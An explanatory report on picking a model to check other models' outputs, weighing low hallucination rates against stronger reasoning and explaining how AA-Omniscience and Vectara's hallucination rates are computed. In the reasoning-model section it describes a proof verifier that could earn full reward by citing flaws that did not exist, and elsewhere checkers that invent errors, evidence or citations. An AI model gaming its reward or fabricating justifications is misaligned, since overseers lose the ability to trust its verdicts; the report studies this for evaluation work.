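# Choosing a model to check other models: low hallucination rates versus stronger reasoning

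## What does a checker model do, and how can it go wrong?

A checker model is a language model, or a smaller text classifier, that judges whether another model's output is correct or supported by evidence. Research papers also call it a verifier or a judge. The model it checks is the generator. Companies use checkers to catch a generator's wrong answers before users see them, and researchers use checkers to grade models on benchmarks. Some builders choose a checker with a low hallucination rate (the share of a given set of outputs that are fabricated or unsupported) even when a model with stronger reasoning is available. Whether that is sensible depends on what information the checker receives and which mistakes it makes.

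A checker might receive a news article and a summary of it, and must return a verdict on each claim in the summary. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had several systems summarise a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summary said, as the article supports, that Goldsmith would contest the mayoral election. Another called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, although the article presents Khan only as Goldsmith's likely rival. A third dated the election to 2016, which is true but not in the article. The first two claims are easy to judge, but the right verdict on the third depends on what the builder asked the checker to do.

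### Four kinds of check

The London example is a check against a source text, and the prompts for such checks can be strict. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, instruct their checkers to flag any claim the context cannot support, "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". The clinical prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) accepts only one verbatim quote from a medical guideline as evidence. The checker also sees the patient's question but may not count it as support. Many source checks use three verdicts instead of two, to separate claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a claim that a company dates from 1850 is "refuted" if the evidence gives 1920 and "insufficient" if the evidence gives no date. Without that rule, according to the paper, a naive judge treats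 missing information as refutation.

A source check does not need a large model. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran one on a laptop with a 184-million-parameter classifier, which estimates the probability that the source entails the claim. It did little better than chance on summaries, partly because it processed only the first 800 characters of documents whose median length was 3,458. Splitting each document into chunks and scoring every sentence against every chunk improved the results considerably.

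In a check against a reference answer, the checker gets a question, an answer known to be right, and the generator's answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the ideal judge as one that follows the reference it is given. Under the prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge must not use outside knowledge and must disregard the intermediate reasoning, so an answer that is right by luck passes.

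Sometimes the checker has only what it remembers from training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. In an example from *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026), the checker sees only the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. This method is fast and needs no database, but the model's memory can be out of date. One test item used by Liu and colleagues states that 19 countries use the euro, a number that changes whenever another country joins.

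In the last kind of check, the model follows a chain of reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, the checker reads a mathematics problem and a solution in numbered steps, and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. One problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then wrongly equates the cosine of 208° with the cosine of 180° − 208°. This sign error leads to an answer of 28° instead of 152°. The checker reports only the earliest error because later steps may be valid algebra applied to a wrong number. It has no document to check the cosine step against, so it must know or rederive the rule.

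A model asked to check a claim against a source may instead rely on what it learned in training, and the builder can't tell this from the verdict. Wang and Stevenson (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, found that off-the-shelf models used as fact-checkers relied more on this parametric knowledge than on the evidence supplied.

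### True but absent from the source

A claim is faithful if it agrees with the evidence supplied, whether that is a source text, a reference answer or an instruction, and factual if it is true of the world. The "2016" in the London summary is factual but unfaithful. If the BBC had misreported the number of votes, a summary that repeated the number would be faithful but false.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two exact tests for answers to short questions. An answer fails the faithfulness test if the reference does not support at least one of its claims. It fails the factual test if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false. The two tests agree when an answer is correct and adds nothing, when it is correct but adds a false detail, and when its main claim is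 wrong. They disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, because that answer fails only the faithfulness test.

That disagreement alone can badly distort a measurement. A human annotator judged 147 of 300 answers from the small model Mistral-7B to be free of factual error. When Valjakka and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a prompt built on the faithfulness test, it flagged 144 of those 147. With a prompt built on the factual test, it flagged only 40 but missed 17 bad answers, up from none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, going from 28 wrongly flagged answers to 24. Both are strong models, but they applied the same loosely worded instruction very differently.

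The right test depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the proper target for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents, where a reader may need to trace each claim to a page. Maynez and colleagues held that a summary may add background knowledge if it is correct, but in their sample over 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that a much larger share of the added content was true. Those summarisers are old, and the share of true additions surely varies with the generator, so it is worth measuring before deciding how strict the checker should be.

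The similar phrase "faithful reasoning" refers instead to whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that it doesn't necessarily.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a generator writes 100 claims, of which 80 are sound and 20 are errors, and a checker gives a verdict on each.

| | Checker passes the claim | Checker flags the claim |
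|---|---|---|
| Sound claims (80) | 72 correct passes | 8 false alarms |
| Errors (20) | 5 misses | 15 catches |

A miss is an error that the checker passes as sound; here there are 5, or 25% of the errors. A false alarm is a sound claim that the checker flags; here there are 8, or 10% of the sound claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of sound claims passed, which here is (75% + 90%) / 2 = 82.5%. Plain accuracy is higher, at 87%, but less informative, because a checker that passed every claim without reading it would score 80% on plain accuracy and 50%, the level of chance, on balanced accuracy.

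A checker can also score poorly by flagging too many genuine items. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on sorting 100 bibliographic entries, half of them genuine and half invalid. The model ERNIE caught all 50 invalid entries but also flagged 44 of the 50 genuine ones. Its balanced accuracy was 56%, the highest of the 13 models.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a checker tends to miss unsupported answers or raise false alarms on sound ones. Liu and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, which generates text, with a decision model from Perplexity, which returns one of a fixed set of verdicts with a probability and no explanation. When checking answers against a source, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The Perplexity model missed 31.5% of the unsupported answers and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%.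 The better choice depends on which error does more harm, so a hospital and a search engine would probably choose differently.

Some studies instead report precision, the share of flags that are correct. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The same checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. Precision does not give the false-alarm rate, because calculating that rate would mean dividing the 53 wrong flags by the number of correct sentences and equations in the papers, which the study did not count.

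Papers on checker models use "false positive" for two opposite errors. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), it means a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), it similarly means a bad proof that passes. Liu and colleagues and Valjakka and colleagues use it for a sound answer that the checker flags. Because "miss" and "false alarm" have only one meaning each, this report uses them instead of "false positive" and "false negative" from here on.

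### How a checker hallucinates

A checker can reach a wrong verdict because it overlooks something or because it makes something up. Liu and colleagues write that a judge that hallucinates while looking for hallucinations "defeats its purpose".

The checker may invent an error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise computer code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical forms of invented error in scientific peer review. A review may complain that a paper lacks a comparison when the paper includes it, misreport a result, or attribute to the paper an assumption it never makes. Adding a second checker does not easily solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tested four specialised verifiers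 on reviews into which false claims had been deliberately inserted, and all four performed close to chance at the level of whole reviews.

A tester who wants to count invented errors needs material with no planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran AI reviewers on unaltered copies of recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Because real papers may contain real mistakes, the researchers tested each objection, using computer algebra for the mathematical ones and running code for the numerical ones. Most systems had a false-flag rate below 10%, and the false flags came mainly from objections to the mathematics.

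A checker model can correctly judge an answer faulty but give an invented error as its reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built answers that cite an internet standard that a later document had already replaced. They counted a catch only if the judge said the standard had been replaced, not if it objected to the content. They also paired each faulty answer with one that cited the same standard on a date when it was still in force. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters would have looked excellent on catches alone, but it flagged almost every old citation, even when the standard was still in force on the given date.

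A checker can also invent evidence. In an example from *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a model checked the claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court after confirmation on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date, yet the model rejected the claim, explaining that the confirmation took place on September 26. The example comes from a test with deliberately corrupted explanations, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs. One defence is to make the checker point to its evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge has rated at least one passage as pointing that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it substitutes "not enough information", a form of abstention. But the judge rates the passages itself, and it can misread a real one.

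The most awkward case is when a checker cites a genuine passage that does not say what the checker claims. Language models often make this mistake when they write answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 legal citations from 15 models and found that 1.6% referred to laws that do not exist and 45.2% to real laws that did not support the point. Those models were answering questions, so the figures don't measure how checkers perform, but a checker that justifies its verdicts with citations is doing similar writing. A database lookup catches the nonexistent laws but not the real ones that fail to support the point.

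Checkers also accept such citations from others. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations and changed only the page number, making it wrong. Models that missed the change accepted the citation because its topic matched. Telling models to verify the page itself made them catch more of the errors but also raise more false alarms.

### What a reasoning model is

The stronger candidates for the checker's job are mostly reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The developer supplies a problem with a known answer, the model writes several attempts, and a program compares each attempt's final answer with the known one. Attempts that match receive a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. Shao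 and colleagues credit this method with improving models from poor to near-perfect results in some mathematics competitions within a year.

The reward in this basic form depends only on the final answer, so a chain with a faulty step earns as much as a flawless one if both end in the right number. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from open models and had experts check the steps. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad set. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often accept invalid proofs, which counts as a miss when the model is used as a checker.

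To fix this, they trained a verifier directly on checking proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to theirs. For a flawed proof, however, the verifier could still get the full reward by giving the right low score and justifying it with flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement. The second model's average quality rating for the verifier's written analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

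## Why would a pipeline use a weaker model as its checker?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and it immediately ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. But its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the firm's benchmark of factual recall, was 86%, against 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.5 failed to answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, Zieminski therefore advised newsletter readers who wanted to keep costs down to draft with GPT-5.5 and verify with Opus 4.7.

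Opus 4.7 was weaker than GPT-5.5 but still a leading model. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a DeepLearning.AI article, puts GPT-5.5 at 60 points on the Intelligence Index and Opus 4.7 at 57, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus models also held the top places in most categories of Arena's leaderboards, which rank models by blind head-to-head comparisons. The advice is therefore not evidence that a much weaker checker would be good enough.

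Zieminski preferred Opus to Grok 4.20, which had a lower hallucination rate (17%), because Opus combined a fairly low rate with high accuracy. Zieminski recommends prompting the model to go through every date, number, name and quotation, name a source for each, and rate its confidence that the source says exactly that. The prompt includes no documents, so a model that can't search the web must check from memory. AA-Omniscience tests something close to this, so the advice is better supported here than it would be for a check against a source text.

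### The same two families in opposite roles

Microsoft had put GPT and Claude in these roles a few weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. In Critique, a feature of its Researcher agent, GPT drafts a report and Claude revises it, according to Microsoft's support page. The company's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), gives reasons other than hallucination rates. Microsoft wanted to separate writing from evaluation and to have a reviewer that ties every key claim to a reliable source. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher than the single-model version in factual accuracy, with slightly larger gains in breadth of analysis and in presentation. But that comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing Claude from the benefit of adding any reviewer.

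GitHub did the opposite with Rubber Duck, a review agent in its coding assistant Copilot that criticises plans and code written by another model. Two weeks after GPT-5.5's launch, GitHub (2026) made it available as a "stronger" reviewer for sessions in which Claude does the work. That is perhaps unsurprising, since reviewing code takes reasoning. The Vera platform is harder to reconcile with the spring advice. Claude writes the answer and GPT is the main fact-checker, according to IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other*.

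### Cost and delay

Builders who pick a clearly weaker checker mostly want to save money and time. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* estimates that GPT-4 would take 2 to 5 seconds and cost 1 to 3 cents per check, while vLLM's chain of small classifiers takes 76 to 162 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. However, the chain's central detector, used alone, misses nearly half of hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. Another classifier filters out wrong flags, but it looks only at passages the detector has flagged, so it cannot catch the hallucinations the detector missed.

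A weaker checker can cost much less to run, though it makes more mistakes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested several language models inside Sauron, a program that checks the work of AI agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the test cost $297.69 and produced 65 wrong verdicts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra cost $64.44 and produced 96, and the smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $7.80 and produced 131. Only some teams would accept about twice as many errors as Sol made for about a thirty-eighth of the price.

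A team that wants a cheap checker can test how well it reproduces a stronger model's verdicts. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared candidates with GPT-6.1 Terra on 40 old answers and chose GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, each of which agreed with Terra on 91% of verdicts. On the 39,195 items of the full study, the two cheap judges agreed with each other on only 82% of the same kind of verdict. That is the lowest possible figure if each still agreed with Terra 91% of the time, so the small trial probably overstated at least one judge's agreement with Terra.

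A pipeline can sometimes save money even with a strong checker, because checking an answer often takes fewer tokens than writing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares GPT-4o solving 181 mathematics problems itself with GPT-4o checking solutions from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. It reports equal accuracy, with an average of 483 tokens per problem when GPT-4o solved and 193 when it checked. A builder with a limited budget could therefore spend it on a strong checker and use a cheaper generator.

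### Independence and strictness

A builder may also want a checker whose errors differ from the generator's. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same training data and blind spots, and says in its documentation, *About the rubber duck agent*, that the use of a different model is deliberate. Similarly, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) used three modest judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, companies that had not made any of the models under test. A builder who wants different errors would reject a checker from the generator's family even if it had the lowest hallucination rate on the market.

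Builders may also want a checker that readily answers "not supported". *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing, and a verifier decides which explanations earn a reward. On a set of mostly mathematical questions, the verifier accepted very few explanations that OpenAI's o4-mini would reject, but rejected many that o4-mini would accept. The researchers kept it as a conservative filter. This makes sense in training, where accepting a bad explanation rewards bad behaviour, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

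But a strict checker is useless if it rejects sound and faulty answers alike. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model answers a question and another challenges the answer. When Gemini Flash-Lite was the challenger, 97.3% of the answers it accepted were right, but so were 90.7% of the answers it did not accept.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) states that a verifier should maximise its catch rate, Pr[reject | invalid], while keeping its false-alarm rate, Pr[reject | valid], below a small tolerance τ. A builder who only asks for a strict model ignores the limit on false alarms.

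### The argument for choosing by hallucination rate

The motive behind the spring advice was to get fewer invented verdicts. A model that makes up facts when it answers questions might also make up errors, or evidence, when it checks. For a published hallucination rate to be a good guide to this, three things must hold:

1. The published rate measures a stable trait of the model.
2. That trait carries over from answering questions to judging answers.
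3. The check does not need reasoning that the chosen model lacks.

Hallucination rate would not be a stable trait of a model if rankings changed whenever testers switched benchmarks, changed the reasoning effort or reworded the instruction to abstain. The rate would then describe the model and the test together, and it might not carry over to a builder's own prompt. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) gives slight evidence of stability on a single benchmark, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both had a rate of 36% on AA-Omniscience. It also shows that choosing by rate can mean a real loss of capability. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had a rate of 28%, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 scored 9 points higher on the Intelligence Index.

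The step from answering to judging is the most doubtful of the three. AA-Omniscience gives the model no document, and the typical failure is a guess, whereas a checker with a source fails by overlooking or misreading something. The step is still somewhat plausible, because a model that admits ignorance may also admit that a document doesn't settle a question. A comparison across many models would refute the premise if, as checkers, those with low hallucination rates made no fewer misses and false alarms than the rest.

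Several of OpenAI's models are strict judges, though one might expect them to be lenient if a habit of guessing carried over to judging. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, had five models look for hallucinations in the same answers. Of 200 answers from one small model, Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 21.5%. In *Remembered as Brief*, GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than the Qwen judge on every model's answers. gauravanand describes GPT-5.2, which graded Critique, as the strictest of the benchmark's three judges.

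None of these is GPT-5.5, and a strict judge may raise more false alarms. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, 68% were confirmed by at least one other judge, compared with 96% for Gemma-4-31B, and the dental study had no correct labels to check the flags against. Still, a high hallucination rate does not imply that a model will accept unsupported claims when it checks another model's work.

Whether a weaker model can reason well enough to do the check depends on the task. A builder could test this for a given pipeline by collecting real errors from it and seeing whether a stronger model catches many that the weaker one misses. Scidonia's *Which Model Should Verify Your Extractions?* describes a similar test on information that a model had extracted from texts. For entities, such as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored exactly the same as Claude Sonnet at roughly one two-hundredth of the price, but for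 events the choice of model mattered.

Other work also suggests that simple support checks don't need a strong model. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) found that small trained classifiers about matched GPT-4o at deciding whether a document contains the answer to a question. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks judges for each task by their predicted reliability. It often picked the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether answers were grounded in their sources, but favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to check completeness. That seems reasonable, since finding what is missing from an answer requires working out what it should contain.

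Specialised training can also make up for a lack of general strength. The medical software company Abridge trained its own model on over 50,000 examples to find claims in clinical notes that the recorded conversation doesn't support. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* reports that the model caught 97% of such claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. These figures don't count false alarms, and Abridge's model may have raised more of them.

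### The case for a stronger checker

Opponents of weak checkers argue that a model can't find errors in work it can't follow. This argument is strongest for long chains of reasoning, where later steps build on earlier ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes systems in which AI agents prove many small results and store them for reuse. If the checker is weak, false results accumulate in the store and ruin the run. The paper concludes that builders who use more computation to generate proofs should also use more to check them.

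*CLUE*, a 2025 paper on verifying solutions, reports how well GPT-4o judged solutions by Polaris-4B, a small but capable reasoning model. In the worst case reported, GPT-4o saw the full reasoning, passed 69.8% of the correct solutions and caught only 27.6% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 48.7%, slightly below chance. When it saw only the final answer, it caught 34.4% of the wrong solutions. GPT-4o is surely much larger than a model with 4 billion parameters, so a checker's strength should be measured by its skill at the task, not its size. A low hallucination rate would not have helped GPT-4o here, because it could not tell good derivations from bad ones.

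Weak checkers also have trouble outside mathematics. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that smaller Qwen and LLaMA models often could not reliably judge whether several answers to one question were consistent, and suggests that the method may need a more capable outside judge. In an MIT Sloan project with the consultancy McKinsey, inexpensive classifiers caught only half of the hallucinations. Some builders therefore use a checker that is stronger than the models it checks. In Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), five small models on one laptop-class machine answered questions, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged whether each cited passage supported the answer. The method fixed 91 answers and introduced 12 new mistakes.

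The monitoring company Datadog chose a compromise between small classifiers and dedicated reasoning models. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier rejected small classifiers because they begin to fail when documents are long and the answer involves layers of reasoning, and avoided reasoning models partly because of their cost. Instead, they prompted GPT-4o to quote the conflicting passages, consider several interpretations and criticise its own findings. On answers that humans had labelled, this prompt achieved an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, of 0.810, compared with 0.777 for a simpler prompt for the same model. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the simpler prompt did better, by 0.862 to 0.844, so prompting a model to imitate reasoning doesn't reliably replace using a model that reasons well.

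## How are hallucination rates measured, and what do they show?

Testers measure hallucination in two main ways. In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions from memory, and the tester counts its wrong answers. In a source-based test, the model writes a summary or an answer from a document, and the tester counts how often the text contains claims the document doesn't support. The spring advice to check GPT-5.5's work with Opus 4.7 relied on rates from a closed-book test.

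### A closed-book test, step by step

That test, AA-Omniscience, had an original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax and law to Python libraries (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated agent drafted each question from an authoritative source, then revised or discarded it. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was too vague, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on a particular web page and not on knowledge of programming. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard.

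The model under test gets no documents or web search, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the answer with the reference answer and gives one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying it isn't certain counts as not attempted.

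Artificial Analysis computes three numbers from these grades. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. Only three of the 36 models in the first round, in November 2025, scored higher. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

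Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Even so, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model with only about 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%.

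Fable's scores include some answers from another Claude model, because Anthropic's default settings redirect some requests that trigger a safety filter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of Intelligence Index tasks, mostly on scientific questions. A builder who turns off this fallback may get somewhat different results.

### What the rate is a share of

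AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get right, not out of all questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 failed to get 32.8 right and answered 72.6% of those wrongly, which makes about 24 wrong answers. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a rate of 63.6%, which makes about 22. The nine-point gap in the rate therefore means that Fable 5.1 gave about two more wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave about two more right ones, so the two models' net scores were level.

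The same arithmetic gives Fable 5.2 a rate of 57%. Subtracting its net score of 67 from its accuracy of 79% leaves 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, out of the 21 it did not get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere between about 51% and 63%.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with two older Claude models and a hypothetical weak model. All counts are per 100 questions, and those for the Claude models are calculated from published scores. The last column shows wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined.

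| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong when it commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Invented weak model | 20 | 24 | 56 | 30% | 55% |

The weak model has about half Fable's hallucination rate but gives twice as many wrong answers. Haiku is a similar, real example. It gave fewer wrong answers than Opus only because it answered far fewer questions, and the answers it gave were more often wrong than right. The last column is more useful for judging a checker that works from memory, because giving a verdict means committing to an answer.

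A low rate still means few wrong answers, because the number of wrong answers per 100 questions can't exceed the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 4 at most, far fewer than Fable. But LFM3-1.7B gives only about 8 at most, and a model that small surely does so by abstaining rather than by knowing the answers. Even a model that declined nine in ten questions at random would never have a rate above 10%. As a checker, it would raise few false alarms but catch almost no errors.

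Jackson and colleagues see a use for models like Haiku in systems with search tools, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. This is a fair argument for using such a model as a checker if it can search and abstains on the right questions.

These rates are also hard to compare because each covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. For Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the board, that was 21 questions in 100. For Haiku it was 84, many of which a stronger model would find easy. Haiku may have found it easier to recognise when it didn't know an answer, because a model that has never encountered a subject has less to mislead it than one that half remembers it. A fairer comparison would use questions that both models failed.

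### How stable are the rates?

In November 2025, Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A year later, two Gemini models have the lowest rates, and Anthropic's best model is at about 57%. Part of the change may come from the new questions, but a builder who still chose a checker by its maker's 2025 reputation would rank Anthropic and Google in the wrong order.

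Even a single model's reported hallucination rate can vary. Fable 5's was 48% in figures from arrowtsx.dev and 63.6% in later figures from Artificial Analysis. Different reasoning effort settings or changes to the fallback might explain the gap. The September figures also imply that Fable 5's net score rose to about 43, from 40 in June.

Developers' own figures are no steadier. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra and later changed the number. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size is tolerable in a score of 80% but very large relative to a rate of 4%.

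Net scores on AA-Omniscience depend little on which of the benchmark's questions are used. Artificial Analysis keeps most questions private and publishes the rest, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991. This is not evidence that the scores would stay consistent on a different task.

General capability was a poor guide to these scores in the first round. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did badly on the index but well on AA-Omniscience. The two measures have since become harder to separate. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the share of non-hallucinated responses another 5%. A chart of the index against hallucination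 rates therefore compares two measures that overlap slightly.

### A source-based test

The best-known source-based table comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations and for answering questions from documents. Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary using only the information in the passage, without inferring anything. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the article. Vectara's own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and a model's rate is the share of its summaries below that score.

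The first version of the table used about 1,000 articles, with a median length of 217 words. So many models did well on them that the table no longer distinguished the best models from one another. In late 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them complex, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose for the leading models, and were higher on the long and complex articles than on the short and simple ones.

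When the new table launched, Google's small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while its far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and missed the top 25. DeepSeek's V3.2 was among the leaders, but its reasoning model R1 was above 10%, as were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the numbers are of little use for choosing a checker today. They are still a reason not to choose by family, because the gap between the two Google models was larger than the gap between many companies.

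Some of that gap might come from summary length, because one unsupported claim can be enough to make a whole summary count as hallucinated. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 15 claims has a 14% chance. A difference in length alone could therefore produce a gap about as wide as the one between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which is worth reading alongside the rate.

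### How accurate are the detectors?

Vectara's rates can only be as good as HHEM. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the open version of HHEM on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. When HHEM judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%. It ranged from 76.6% on summaries from older systems to 52.6% on FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries by ten more recent models. These unflattering results are more convincing because several of the researchers worked at Vectara.

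FaithBench is an unfair test for HHEM because its articles were chosen for disagreement among several detectors, including HHEM. HHEM, which has only 110 million parameters, also did well for its size. The best average in the comparison was 77.4%, from GPT-4o with a carefully chosen prompt. Vectara's newer table uses a commercial version of HHEM that these tests did not include and that may well be better.

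A detector's mistakes distort low rates the most. Suppose a model hallucinates in a share h of its summaries, and the detector misses a share m of the hallucinated ones and raises false alarms on a share f of the sound ones. The published rate will be

h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f.

If a detector misses 20% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of accurate outputs, a model with a true hallucination rate of 2% gets a published rate of 6.5%, most of it from false alarms. A model with a true rate of 6% gets 9.5%. The detector's errors inflate both rates and shrink the threefold difference between the models to a factor of about 1.5.

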